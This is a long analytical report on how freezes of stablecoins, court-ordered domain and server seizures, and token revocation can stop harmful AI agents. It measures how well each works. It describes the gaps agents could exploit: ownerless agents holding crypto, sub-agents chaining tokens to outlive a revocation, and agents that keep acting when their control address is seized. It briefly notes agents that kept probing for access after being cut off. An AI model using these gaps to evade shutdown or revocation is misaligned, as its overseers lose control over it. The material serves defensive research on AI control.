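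After the US sanctioned the crypto mixer Tornado Cash, its contracts kept running, but companies around it withdrew. Circle froze the USDC held in the contracts, a code-sharing site removed the source code, and the project's website went offline. Chainalysis, which sells sanctions-compliance software, found that deposits fell by 68 per cent in the following 30 days. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York reported in 2024 that the number of transactions and the variety of users had dropped and stayed down, but that net deposits had recovered. The sanctions therefore seem to have put off ordinary users more than determined ones. In March 2024, Elliptic reported that North Korean hackers had returned to Tornado Cash after the authorities closed another mixer they had been using.

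Six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury in a case funded by the exchange Coinbase. On 26 November 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The sanctions statute lets the president block property in which a foreign person has an interest. The court reasoned that property must be something a person can own and exclude others from using. Nobody can exclude others from using contracts that cannot be altered, so the court held that these contracts are not property and the Treasury could not list them. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list in March 2025, and a month later a federal judge in Texas barred the Treasury from relisting it.

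Being software doesn't make an agent immune from sanctions. The ruling concerned code that nobody owns or can switch off, whereas an AI agent runs on computers that somebody rents or owns, and whoever controls the account can change its instructions. Large AI models are far too big to run inside a blockchain contract, but an agent could keep its money in an unchangeable one. The government could not sanction that contract, but it could sanction a person who used it, and issuers could block stablecoins held there, as Circle did in 2022.

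Coins are harder to freeze when no one controls the agent that holds them. If the trading agent's company has dissolved and no foreign person has an interest in its coins, there may be nothing the government can list under the statute, even though the coins are clearly things a person can own. The court didn't consider that situation. Its ruling binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and Congress could amend the statute. People who build such systems can still be prosecuted. In August 2025 a jury convicted Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, though it could not agree on two more serious charges.

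### The duty to be able to freeze

Tether and Circle built their freeze functions by choice. The GENIUS Act, which Trump signed in July 2025, requires companies that issue payment stablecoins in the United States to have the technical means to seize, freeze, burn or prevent the transfer of their coins, and to use them when they receive a lawful order. The order must come from a court or a federal agency, identify the coins or accounts with reasonable particularity, and be open to review or appeal. US platforms may not offer a foreign issuer's stablecoin unless that issuer can also comply with such orders.

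The Act gave regulators until 18 July 2026 to write detailed rules, and in April 2026 two Treasury offices proposed the part that covers sanctions and money laundering. The Act takes effect by 18 January 2027, even if some rules are unfinished. Its requirements for an order address some of the complaints about Canada's 2022 freeze, which affected people no court or agency had named. But the Act sets no limit in hours, and an issuer that waited for a court order would have been too late to freeze the Binance money. The fast freezes of 2026 depended on issuers being willing to act before the law required it.

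FATF's non-binding guidance covers a wider range of controls. It contrasts deny-listing, the usual method, in which the issuer blocks addresses it knows to be bad, with allow-listing, in which only approved addresses can hold the coin. A Swiss financial institution plans to issue an allow-listed coin, and banks would check the people behind each wallet. An agent can create a new address instantly, so a deny list always lags behind it. Under an allow list, the trading agent could not start using a new address unless a person vouched for it. The drawback, which FATF acknowledges, is that people who want privacy would move to other coins.

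According to the report, a stablecoin's issuer may also be unable to freeze wrapped coins, which are versions of the stablecoin that other companies create on other blockchains. FATF has tried to measure how much money passes directly between unhosted wallets, but the analysis companies' data differed too much to give a reliable figure.

### What agents pay in crypto today

Agents' own payments are tiny compared with these sums. The best-known system is x402, which Coinbase introduced in May 2025. A website answers an agent's request with a price, the agent signs a stablecoin payment, usually in USDC, and the site delivers the page or data. In March 2026 the crypto news site CoinDesk, citing the data company Artemis, reported about 131,000 payments a day, worth some $28,000 in total, or roughly 20 cents each. About half looked artificial, such as tests and attempts to inflate the numbers.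 By comparison, stablecoins worth $156 billion changed hands in a day in October 2025, according to FATF.

Transaction counts, which promoters of these systems like to quote, are therefore a poor measure of how much agents spend. The data also miss ordinary transfers by agents, because on a blockchain these look the same as a person's. A figure from March may also be badly out of date by December. If the volume had doubled every month from March to December, it would have reached about $14 million a day, still very small beside $156 billion.

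For now these payments favour Denton's side, because agents mostly pay in a coin whose issuer can block them. Because the volume is low, rules could also still shape the system before many sellers depend on it.

### Do points of control persist?

Of Denton's two replies to the objection that agents can use crypto, the one about hubs has held up well. Two issuers stopped between $1.8 billion and $2.3 billion in one evening, and 72 per cent of Bybit's stolen ether went through a single service. But a hub is useful only if someone there is willing or obliged to refuse, and THORChain's operators were neither.

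His other reply, that an agent must convert crypto into ordinary money to buy anything that matters, is weaker than it was in 2025. FATF describes cases in which buyers paid for prohibited goods directly in stablecoins, including North Korean deals in military equipment settled in USDT. Such buyers can avoid the exchanges, but the issuer can still freeze their coins, and some seem to be moving away from USDT as a result. CoinGape's *Tether CEO Claims Wallet Freezes Cut Iran-Linked Stablecoin Volumes by 94%* (2026) cites a TRM Labs estimate that USDT's share of the volume in Iran-linked wallets fell from 67 per cent in 2025 to 14 per cent in August 2026, a decline that Tether presents as a success.

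These figures are consistent with two different outcomes. Suppose the wallets moved $100 in 2025, with $67 in USDT and $33 in other coins. If they still move $100, then $14 is in USDT and $86 is in coins that Tether cannot freeze, so the freezes mainly changed which coin Iran uses. If the other coins stayed at $33, USDT must have fallen to about $5 and the total to $38, so Tether's freezes would have removed more than 60 per cent of the trade. TRM Labs could show which happened by publishing the totals along with the shares.

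The evidence supports Denton's weak claim about friction for agents that use issued stablecoins, but not the strong claim for an agent that already holds ether or bitcoin and can find sellers who accept it. Small sums are also easier to hide than large ones. The Bybit thieves had to convert over a billion dollars while the whole industry watched, whereas an agent that needs $5,000 to rent a server might attract no attention.

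Issuers could help show how far his claim extends by publishing, for every freeze, when they received the request, when the first employee signed, when the block took effect, and how much the address held at each point. A few thousand such records would show how much money leaves the address at each stage, so researchers would not have to rely on estimates from companies that sell tracing or recovery services.

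The other measurement is the share of sellers that accept ether without proof of identity. Researchers could try to buy from a random sample of 400 firms that rent out computers, sell software access or hire out workers, which would give a result accurate to within about five percentage points. If only 2 per cent of the sellers agreed, an agent cut off from stablecoins and banks would struggle to spend what it had left, though even a few willing sellers might be enough for an agent that needs only one server. If 40 per cent agreed, blocking its other money would hardly limit what it could buy. Repeating the test every year would show whether the points of control that Denton relies on are disappearing.

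## What do court-ordered seizures of domains and servers achieve?

Freezing an agent's money leaves its website and server running. The fraud gang's agent might send victims to a copy of a bank's login page and collect its orders from a server that the gang rents. Other computers usually find the page and the server through a system that translates domain names into numerical addresses. For each ending, such as .com, one company, called the registry, keeps the master list of names, and firms called registrars sell names to the public. If a court orders the registry to change an entry, the name leads somewhere else, whether or not the gang agrees.

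### From the application to the hearing

In the United States, both prosecutors and private companies can obtain these orders. Prosecutors seeking a seizure warrant must show a judge probable cause to believe that criminals used the domain. A company sues the people behind the domain, often without knowing their names. Microsoft has done this since 2010, because criminals often imitate or attack its products. In its 2020 case against Trickbot, a network of infected computers, it argued that the criminals were abusing its trademark, according to *Microsoft tries to take down a global criminal botnet* (Bajak, 2020). *Microsoft and partners cut off key Trickbot botnet infrastructure* (Help Net Security, 2020) reports that it also claimed copyright in its software code, for the first time in such a case. Companies can also rely on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law Amazon used against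 Perplexity.

A judge normally hears both sides before deciding. But criminals who are warned can move to new domains before the hearing, so the company asks for a temporary restraining order without notice. Federal rules allow this only if sworn statements show that immediate and irreparable harm would occur before the other side could respond. The company's lawyer must also explain in writing why the defendants should not be warned. The court usually keeps the case secret until the order takes effect.

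The court addresses the order to registries, registrars and hosting firms, even though nobody accuses them of anything. Verisign, the registry for .com, has its headquarters in Virginia, which is one reason the federal court there handles many of these cases. The registry usually redirects the name to a server the company controls, called a sinkhole. The sinkhole can show visitors a notice, and it records which infected computers connect to it for instructions, so that someone can warn their owners. After a 2025 action against Lumma Stealer, a program that steals passwords, Microsoft received more than 1,300 domains for this purpose, according to ITPro's *394,000 Windows devices have been infected with Lumma Stealer malware*.

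| Step | What happens | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | The company links domains and servers to the abuse and prepares sworn statements | Weeks to months |
| Application | A judge reads them in private and signs the order | Hours to a few days |
| Execution | Registries and hosts act at an agreed hour | Hours, sometimes after several days of coordination |
| Redirection | Other computers discard the old address | Minutes to two days |
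| Hearing | The defendants can contest the order | Within 14 days, or 28 with an extension |
| Final judgment | The court makes the order permanent, often because nobody appeared | Months to over a year |

Microsoft obtained its Trickbot order on 6 October 2020 and announced the action on 12 October. As with sanctions freezes, the legal part is quick because investigators have already found the target. A defendant can ask the court to lift the order before the hearing, on two days' notice. Criminals rarely do, since they would have to appear in court, but even two days might be expensive for an innocent business that has lost its domain.

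### Most of Trickbot's servers

Trickbot was a network of more than a million infected computers, which criminals used to steal from bank accounts and spread ransomware. The computers took instructions from a much smaller number of control servers. A court order let Microsoft disable those servers' IP addresses and make their contents inaccessible, according to SiliconANGLE (2020).

By 18 October Microsoft and its partners had disabled 62 of the 69 TrickBot servers they first identified. The criminals tried to add 59 more, and Microsoft disabled 58 of those, bringing the total to 120 of 128 servers, or 94 per cent (Vumetric, *Microsoft Says Most TrickBot Servers Are Down*, 2020). One hosting provider acted less than six minutes after being notified (Dice, 2020). The US court order covered only servers in the United States, so Microsoft needed help from partners abroad to disable the others.

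All of these figures come from Microsoft and count servers rather than thefts. Researchers were reporting renewed Trickbot activity about a week after the order, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft: 94% of Trickbot's infrastructure disabled*. In February 2021, four months after the order, the security company Check Point ranked Trickbot as the most widespread malware in its monthly index. Trickbot had clearly survived, although the police shutdown of a rival network, Emotet, in January may have helped it reach first place. The US military's Cyber Command had also attacked Trickbot in autumn 2020, so Microsoft's action may not have caused all of the disruption.

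The seizure also did not remove the malware from the infected computers, so the gang could regain control of any that its new servers reached. Black Lotus Labs, one of Microsoft's partners, expected the seizure only to raise the gang's costs, which is Denton's weak claim about friction.

### The customers of No-IP

No-IP, a service run by the Nevada company Vitalwerks, gives people a fixed name for a home computer or security camera whose numerical address keeps changing. Criminals used such names to control infected computers. On 30 June 2014, Microsoft took over 23 of Vitalwerks's domains under a court order granted without notice to the company. Microsoft had listed about 18,000 names on those domains as malicious.

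Microsoft planned to block only those names, but its servers also failed to pass on traffic for the others. Vitalwerks said that about 4 million names belonging to 1.8 million customers stopped working. If that is right, the order cut off roughly 220 legitimate names for each one on Microsoft's list. Microsoft blamed a technical error. It had returned the domains by 3 July, and on 9 July the companies announced a settlement in which Microsoft accepted that Vitalwerks was not knowingly involved.

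The security company Kaspersky said the seizure had disrupted at least a quarter of the advanced hacking groups it was tracking. Vitalwerks complained that Microsoft had never contacted it and said it would have blocked the malicious names itself. An order without notice makes sense when a warning would reach the criminals, but Vitalwerks was an identifiable American company with an abuse department, and a request to it might have cut off the 18,000 names without affecting the others.

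### Two measurements of one seizure

The best-measured recent operation targeted Tycoon 2FA, a service that rented fake Microsoft and Google login pages to criminals. The pages captured the codes victims typed as a second security check, so the criminals could get into accounts protected by more than a password. By mid-2025 the service accounted for about 62 per cent of the phishing attempts Microsoft blocked, according to Microsoft's *Defending the gates* (2026).

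On 4 March 2026 Microsoft announced that it had seized 330 domains under an order from a federal court in New York. Police in six European countries seized other infrastructure, and the internet company Cloudflare removed parts that lay outside the US court's reach. Cloudflare says it timed its action to coincide with the domain seizures.

CrowdStrike's *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown* found that Tycoon2FA activity among CrowdStrike's customers fell to 25 per cent of its pre-takedown level on 4 and 5 March, then returned to normal. But Microsoft (2026) reported that by June the service's phishing email was at about 8 per cent of its average for the second half of 2025.

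Microsoft gives message counts for May and June. Working backwards from its monthly percentage changes gives approximate counts for the earlier months:

| Month | Phishing emails linked to Tycoon 2FA |
|---|---|
| Average, July to December 2025 | 15.1 million |
| December 2025 | about 13 million |
| January 2026 | about 6 million |
| February | about 8.7 million |
| March (the seizure) | about 7.4 million |
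| April | about 5.8 million |
| May | 1.5 million |
| June | 1.2 million |

The volume had more than halved in January, before the seizure. Microsoft thinks the holidays and its earlier action against RedVDS, a firm that rented computers to many Tycoon customers, may explain this. The June figure is still 86 per cent lower than February's, but most of that drop came in May, two months after the seizure, so something else may have contributed.

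The two companies' results don't contradict each other. CrowdStrike counted break-ins that its staff had to deal with and published figures only for March, when Microsoft's email count had also fallen by only 15 per cent. Microsoft counted emails and was judging its own operation. Its figures don't show that phishing in general declined. Digital Today reports that phishing with fake human-verification puzzles rose 125 per cent in March, to 11.9 million attacks. Microsoft says that customers of a disrupted service often move to another, and that Tycoon had gained customers this way.

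The operators also moved to Russian .ru domains, which rose to more than 41 per cent of Tycoon's domains after the seizure. A US court can't simply order the Russian registry to give them up.

Lumma Stealer recovered sooner. In May 2025 Microsoft obtained an order from a federal court in Georgia and seized or blocked about 2,300 domains, while the Justice Department seized the program's central control system, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* (2025). The security company Trend Micro saw the number of customer accounts Lumma targeted dip slightly that month, then return to its usual level in June and July.

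### Attack-for-hire sites

Researchers have studied seizures most closely in the market for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Sites called booters sell these attacks for a few dollars a month, often to teenagers who want to disconnect an opponent from an online game.

In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues used records of attacks logged by decoy machines that look useful to attackers, and the running totals of attacks that booters advertise on their own sites. They modelled the weekly number of attacks the decoys recorded between June 2016 and April 2019, allowing for underlying growth, seasons and school holidays, and looked for periods when the number fell well below the prediction.

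In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 domains and announced three arrests. Over the next ten weeks there were about 32 per cent fewer attacks than expected (the model's coefficient is −0.393, and e^−0.393 ≈ 0.68). The total reduction equalled about 3.2 weeks of expected attacks.

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied a larger campaign. In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those operating. In May 2023 the police seized 13 more domains belonging to 11 booters.

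| Event | Fewer attacks | Lasted | Equivalent in weeks without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hacker forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Police seize Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| The FBI seizes 15 domains, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |
| The FBI seizes 49 domains, December 2022 | 20–40% | at most about 6 weeks | 1.2–2.4 |
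| Police seize 13 domains, May 2023 | No clear drop | – | – |

The forum closure prevented the most attacks by this measure, but no court ordered it. The forum's owner acted after a phone call from an FBI agent. Customers lost the place where they compared booters and looked for new ones, although the arrests and publicity that autumn may also have deterred some of them. After the Webstresser seizure, which Dutch police led, attacks on Dutch targets more than doubled, probably in revenge.

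Vu and colleagues could follow the seized sites unusually closely because the police redirected the domains to a page the researchers ran. Of the 48 booters seized in the first wave, 25 returned, half within 19 hours. All 11 seized in the second wave returned, after a median of 42 hours. Nine of those 11 had already come back once, so the second wave mostly hit operators who were determined to continue.

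Some operators of booters (DDoS-for-hire services) had prepared for seizure. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues, 2019) found that one booter whose domain the FBI seized in December 2018 was busy again three days later on a domain registered six months before the seizure. Customers could log in with their old passwords, so the operator still had the customer records.

The seizures did little to limit the sites' time online. The second wave came 142 days after the first. By the earlier formula for the share of time a target can act, D / (D + R), a site that loses its domain every 142 days and needs 42 hours to return is online about 99 per cent of the time. To keep it offline half the time, the police would have to find and seize each new domain within 42 hours of the site's return.

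The booters' replacement domains attracted 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than the originals, because many customers didn't know the new names or no longer trusted them. But the number of attacks recovered within about six weeks. Two large booters, which accounted for over half of the attacks that booters reported, had survived both waves of seizures, and new small ones appeared.

These estimates have weaknesses. Attacks often fall around Christmas, so the 2022 seizure may have achieved less than the table suggests. The size of the drop also varies across the four counts that Vu and colleagues used. Their model coefficients imply reductions of 39 and 43 per cent in attacks recorded by two networks of decoy machines, but only 16 per cent in a security company's count of the same type of attack and 13 per cent in the booters' own totals. Vu and colleagues also estimate that the 2018 effect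 lasted about six weeks, while the other study's estimate is ten.

Some operators also moved their domains beyond the reach of US courts. The share of seized domains registered in the United States fell from 88 per cent in the first wave to 69 per cent in the second. Police have kept seizing domains, including 53 more in April 2026 (The Hacker News, 2026). *Taking Down Booters* (2025), the researchers' summary on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, sets the modest goal of keeping the market from ever feeling stable.

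### Revoking the keys before seizing the site

In July 2024 Microsoft discovered that a group it calls Storm-2139 was using API keys stolen from Microsoft customers to access the company's Azure OpenAI service. The group's software used the keys to make images that the service was supposed to block, including sexual images of celebrities.

Microsoft revoked the group's access before going to court. It filed its suit under seal in Virginia in December, about five months after the discovery, and the court unsealed it in January, according to The Record. The court let Microsoft seize a website at the centre of the scheme. According to teiss, the aims were to dismantle the group's infrastructure, identify its members and gather evidence.

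Revoking the keys first made sense because Microsoft could do that itself, while a seizure required a judge. Waiting for the judge would have left the keys working for months. If Microsoft had only revoked the keys, the group could have continued with other stolen keys and kept its website. The seizure also helped identify people. TechTarget reports that suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

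Microsoft could revoke access only to its own service. In its amended complaint, Microsoft (2025) alleges that one defendant also had what appeared to be stolen Google keys, which only Google could revoke.

### Agents that take no orders from an address

Seizing a domain affects an agent only if the agent, its operator or its victims depend on that name. Trickbot's infected computers did, because they could do little without orders. An agent that checks a fixed address for its next task also depends on that address, and whoever takes it over might be able to send the agent orders as well as cut it off. In April 2011 the US government, with a court's permission, replaced the servers that controlled a network of infected computers called Coreflood. The replacement servers told the malware to stop running. Within about ten days, daily requests from infected computers in the United States fell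 from nearly 800,000 to under 100,000. A court-approved stop message could work the same way on an agent that obeys whatever its control address sends. It would fail if the operator had made the agent check that its orders are genuine, as a careful operator would.

An AI agent often needs far fewer orders than ordinary malware because it can receive a goal once and work out the steps itself. If the agent's goal and model are both on the gang's own computer, seizing a control address only stops the gang from sending it new instructions through that address. This could even make things worse if the gang wanted to call the agent off.

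The agents that attacked Hugging Face used public services and other people's accounts rather than taking orders from a criminal server. Seizing those services' domains would have repeated the No-IP mistake of cutting off legitimate customers. Asking each service to close the accounts involved would have been quicker and would have avoided that harm.

A seizure is more useful against an agent that needs victims to find it. If the gang's agent collects money through a false shop, its replacement shop will start with few visitors, as the booters' did. But the agent may replace the shop faster than people can. Booter operators took a median of eight hours to get a new domain working after the first wave of seizures and two hours after the second. CrowdStrike found that Tycoon's operators already used AI to make convincing decoy pages quickly. An agent that emails each victim a fresh link doesn't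 need them to remember an old name, so it may not see the same 80 to 90 per cent drop in visits.

Seizing the server an agent runs on is much stronger than seizing a domain, because it stops the agent itself. This would work against the trading agent whose company has dissolved, because the government can bring a civil forfeiture case against property without finding an owner. Seizing the server would not freeze the agent's coins. If the agent had copies elsewhere, the order would have to reach every host at about the same time.

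Seizures, like complaints to the card networks, take weeks to prepare, so they work better against a lasting business than against a single attack. Investigators could prepare faster by drafting standard applications and agreeing on contacts with registries in advance, but this would not settle who should hold such powers over agents.

Seizures work partly by frightening people. Some booter operators quit after the first wave of seizures, and Collier and colleagues think many customers gave up because they realised that buying attacks was a crime. A police notice on a seized page could frighten a gang running an agent, but it would not have this effect if nobody controlled the agent.

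### Seizing on random dates

Police could learn much more from future seizures by choosing their timing at random. They now carry out many seizures just before Christmas, when attacks are usually common but often dip around the holiday itself, which makes the effect hard to measure. If they prepared a case and then randomly picked one of the next ten weeks for the seizure, other events would be less likely to coincide with it. Over a dozen seizures, researchers could compare the weeks after each one with the weeks in which it could have happened but didn't.

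Someone other than the company that carried out the seizure should count the results, using a measure chosen beforehand. For Tycoon, that would have meant counting emails and successful break-ins separately for at least six months. The count should also cover rival services, to show how many customers moved to them.

None of this would answer the question about agents, because the targets so far have been businesses and malware that people control. Researchers could add domains to the test network of simulated banks and mail services suggested earlier. They could give one group of agents their tasks through a fixed address and another group a single goal at the start, then seize the domain in half the runs. They should record whether each agent stops, carries on with its last task or looks for new instructions. With forty seizures in each group, they could estimate the share of agents that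 stop to within about 15 percentage points. In further runs, they could send a stop message from the seized address to see how often agents obey it.

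## How quickly do revoked keys and tokens stop working?

Microsoft could revoke the stolen Azure keys without a court order because it both issued and checked them. Often, though, one company issues a credential and others check it. How long the credential keeps working after it is revoked then depends on how those other companies learn of the revocation, and the delay can grow to hours when agents start other agents.

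### Why a token can outlive its revocation

The bakery's API key for freight quotes is easy to cut off. The freight company checks its own records for the key at each request, so once somebody deletes it, the next request normally fails.

Access tokens are harder to revoke. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a proposal for an internet standard, describes two common styles. A reference token is a string that points to a record at the authorization server. The mail server has to check the token with the authorization server, and the token doesn't work if the record is gone. A self-contained token carries its own permissions, an expiry time and the authorization server's signature. The mail server verifies the signature with a public key and checks the expiry time and permissions itself, without contacting the authorization server.

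If the bakery's agent has a self-contained token valid from 09:00 to 10:00 and the owner withdraws her permission at 09:10, the agent can keep reading her mail for another 50 minutes, even though every server is working as intended. If revocations come at random moments, a one-hour token keeps working for an average of 30 minutes after revocation. Many companies accept this delay because the check is quick and the mail server keeps working when the authorization server is down.

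### Lifetimes, lookups and signals

The simplest remedy is to shorten token lifetimes. After a revocation, the authorization server refuses to renew the token, so a five-minute token works for at most five more minutes. Shorter lifetimes also mean more renewals. With 10,000 agents, the server handles about three renewals a second if tokens last an hour and 33 if they last five minutes. Surapani and colleagues point out that a lifetime set in minutes is also a poor match for a task, because the token may still be valid when the task is over or may expire halfway through.

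A service can instead check with the issuer each time a token is used, so a revoked token stops working almost immediately. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026), a proposal for agent credentials, notes that each check requires a trip across the network, which slows every transaction. To reduce this delay, services often store (cache) each answer for a few minutes. With a five-minute cache, a revoked token can keep working for up to five minutes, the same maximum as for a token that expires after five minutes. If agents use only one service, the two approaches also put about the same load on the issuer.

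An issuer can also publish a compressed list of revoked tokens that services download periodically. Parecki mentions a draft standard for such lists as one way to revoke self-contained tokens.

An issuer can push a revocation signal to services. According to South, the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets organisations notify one another of security events, so a revocation can spread in close to real time. A related protocol, OpenID Provider Commands, lets an identity provider (the service through which a user signs in to others) instruct a service to end that user's session.

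Parecki's draft covers an earlier step, in which an employer's identity provider or a security tool asks the issuer to revoke a user's tokens. After one request naming the user, the authorization server must revoke all of that user's refresh tokens and make the user sign in again before it issues new ones. It should also invalidate the user's access tokens, but the draft doesn't require this because it may be technically infeasible. A success reply means only that revocation has begun, and a separate notice of completion is optional.

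Requests under Parecki's draft name a user, so if the bakery's agent works under the owner's identity, a request to stop it also logs her out on all her devices. Anyone who stole a credential for sending these requests could lock out many people, so Parecki recommends that such credentials allow nothing else and cover only the sender's own users. The draft expired in August 2026. Anyone may submit such a draft, and the Internet Engineering Task Force has not endorsed this one.

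| Method | Time until a service refuses the agent | Main cost | If the issuer is unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived tokens | Up to the token's lifetime | More renewals | Every agent works until its token expires, then stops |
| Lookup at each use | Almost none, or up to the cache time | A network request for each check | The service must refuse everyone or accept unchecked tokens |
| Published list | Up to the time between downloads | Publishing and fetching the list | The service uses an old list |
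| Pushed signal | Seconds if the signal arrives, otherwise until the token expires | Each service must receive signals and act on them | Services hear nothing, which looks the same as having nothing to revoke |
| Global revocation request | Depends on how services check the access tokens | Every authorization server must support it and protect it from misuse | The request fails and the sender has to try again |

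The last column matters most when someone is resisting the cut-off. If a mail server accepts tokens it can't check, a fraud gang can keep using a revoked token by blocking the server's connection to the issuer, but if the server refuses them, a fault at the issuer stops thousands of harmless agents. A bank should probably refuse large payments when it can't check the token, while a weather service can safely accept unchecked tokens for an hour.

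### One revocation, three generations of agents

Access can continue for longer after revocation when an agent makes tokens for its sub-agents without contacting the issuer. Suppose every token lasts 60 minutes and the owner revokes the parent agent's access at 09:00, just after the parent has received its token. The services accept self-contained tokens and don't learn of the revocation.

If each token lasts one hour and a parent agent receives its own at 09:00, it can make a child agent a token at 09:59 that expires at 10:59. At 10:58 the child can make a grandchild a token that expires at 11:58. Between them, the three agents have access from 09:00 to 11:58, almost three hours. With n generations and a token lifetime of T, the limit is n × T, so ten generations could keep access for nearly ten hours.

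A rule that no child's token may expire later than its parent's brings the limit back to one hour, because every token in the family then ends by 10:00. Services can enforce the rule without hearing from the issuer if each token carries the expiry times of its ancestors. With lookup at each use, a five-minute cache and a revocation that reaches the children, the limit is five minutes. If the agents together place a £60 order every five minutes, the rules compare as follows:

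| Rule | Longest access after revocation | Orders placed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child's token may outlive its parent's | 3 hours | 36 | £2,160 |
| A child's token ends no later than its parent's | 1 hour | 12 | £720 |
| Lookup, five-minute cache, revocation reaches the children | 5 minutes | 1 | £60 |

The last row depends on the revocation reaching the child tokens. If the service looks up only the grandchild's own token, which nobody has revoked, it will accept the token until it expires. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens* describes a fix in which each token refers to its parent and the service checks every ancestor. At 15 milliseconds a lookup, checking a chain of four tokens takes 60 milliseconds and a chain of forty takes 0.6 seconds, which would be noticeable if an agent made hundreds of calls.

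Another approach ties a child's access to regular proof that its parent is still running with valid authority. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) credits an earlier design, Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials, with using this method to limit how long a cut-off child can act. If the proof is due every minute and services tolerate one miss, a child loses access within about two minutes. But all of a parent's children also lose access if the parent merely crashes.

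Revoking everything below an agent can also cut off too much. Suppose a delivery agent works for both the bakery and a café, and the bakery withdraws its permission. *VERA* (2026), a design for workflows that cross organisations, requires the system to remove only the withdrawn link and to leave an agent active if another valid chain of authority supports it. The delivery agent can therefore keep working for the café.

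To do this, an issuer must record who granted each permission as well as who has access today. *ResidualAuth* (2026) gives the example of an agent that schedules a data export, after which the organisation revokes its grant to the agent's manager. The export should fail if the agent's permission came only through the manager, and should run if someone else had independently granted it. Before the revocation, the list of who can do what can be the same in both cases, so the issuer can't use that list alone to decide whether the export should run.

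### When the signal arrives and the calls continue

A pushed revocation signal can reach a company without reaching the machines that enforce it. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides a revocation into six stages, C0 to C5. It models gateways, programs that sit between agents and tools and decide whether to allow each request.

| Stage | What has happened | What could still be wrong |
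|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation | Nobody else knows |
| C1 | The signal is waiting to go out | It may never leave |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged it | The receiver may lose it |
| C3 | The receiver has checked and stored it | The gateways may not have it |
| C4 | Every gateway has installed the block | An action may still get through |
| C5 | No further action has taken effect during a set period | An unlisted gateway, or a later call |

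The researchers tested the gap between C3 and C4 on 16 rented servers. They sent a revocation signal to two receivers, each responsible for four gateways, and blocked only the link between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the signal. Of the 225 calls in each round, 112 went to the four gateways behind the blocked link, and all 112 took effect. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and in 30 more on a second set of servers. When the link worked, none of the 225 calls took effect.

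The proportion, just under half, depends on how many calls the researchers sent to those four gateways, so it doesn't measure how often real revocations fail. The experiment shows that the sender's evidence can be the same whether or not the revocation worked. Liu and colleagues also prove the general case, that two systems can have identical records up to C3 while a gateway in one of them still accepts the revoked agent. By the same reasoning, the success reply in Parecki's draft can't confirm that an agent has lost its access.

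Another test used an AI agent that chose its own next step in ten file and database tasks. The researchers revoked its access after its first tool call. When the gateways enforced the revocation, the agent made 31 more calls over 20 runs, and the gateways refused them all. With the broken link, it made 344 calls, and 145 of them changed a file or a database.

An average of about 1.6 refused calls per run suggests that this agent soon gave up, unlike the OpenAI agents that kept looking for other ways in. It ran on a small, older model, GPT-4.1 mini, and had nothing to gain from persisting, so the result is weak evidence of how a capable agent with a harmful goal would behave. But it supports the guess that an ordinary company's agent may stop when its token stops working.

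### Orders already in the queue

Even if every service immediately rejects the revoked token, work the agent started earlier may continue. Suppose the bakery's agent orders 400 sacks of flour from the mill on Monday for dispatch on Friday, and the owner revokes all the agent's access on Tuesday. The mill checked the agent's authority when it accepted the order and has no reason to check again, so the flour still arrives on Friday. Similarly, emails the agent scheduled can still go out, and a sub-agent with its own account can keep working.

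*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes the condition an operator would need to confirm before saying that a long-running agent's work has ended. Zhu and Wang call it root-scoped quiescence. The root is the original grant of authority, such as the owner's permission to the agent, and it is quiescent when nothing new can happen under that authority.

One paper begins with a case in which the usual signs of success are not enough. A remote program works under two separate grants, A and B. Work under A has put a message in a queue and made a reservation with a provider. The person in charge then cancels the task and receives confirmation, revokes the token, and sees the agent's process exit. All three observations are true, but the queue has already accepted the message, and the remote program can still turn the reservation into a real transaction.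 Shutting down the remote program would also be wrong, because it has legitimate work to do under B.

Their protocol works in five steps:

1. The issuer records in a permanent ledger that grant A has ended. Nobody can obtain new permissions under it from then on.
2. A coordinator finds the jobs, messages, reservations and sub-agents that rely on A. Work that B would also permit may continue, but only after an explicit switch to B.
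3. Each service where the work could take effect puts up a fence, a rule that refuses anything under A from that moment. It also lists what it had accepted before.
4. The services match up every message that passed between them, one by one. Otherwise two services could each truthfully report an empty queue while a message was travelling from one to the other.
5. A verifier combines the services' signed reports into a verdict of Quiescent, Not-Quiescent or Indeterminate. Waiting longer never turns either of the other verdicts into Quiescent.

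Zhu and Wang tested a working version on 17 cases, and all 17 ended as they had specified beforehand. The most informative cases all started with a job already scheduled. In two, the controller only cancelled the task, and the job took effect after the confirmation. In a third, the ledger recorded the end of the grant but the service had no fence, and the job still took effect. In two others, the ledger recorded the end of the grant and the service had a fence, and the service refused the job. The fence also held in one case where the system restarted and another where a second process was using out-of-date information.

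These tests ran locally with simulated services, and Zhu and Wang wrote both the protocol and the expected results. The tests therefore support the design's logic, in particular that ending a grant at the issuer is not enough unless the action is also refused where it happens. They do not show whether a mill or a bank would put up a fence, or how long it would take.

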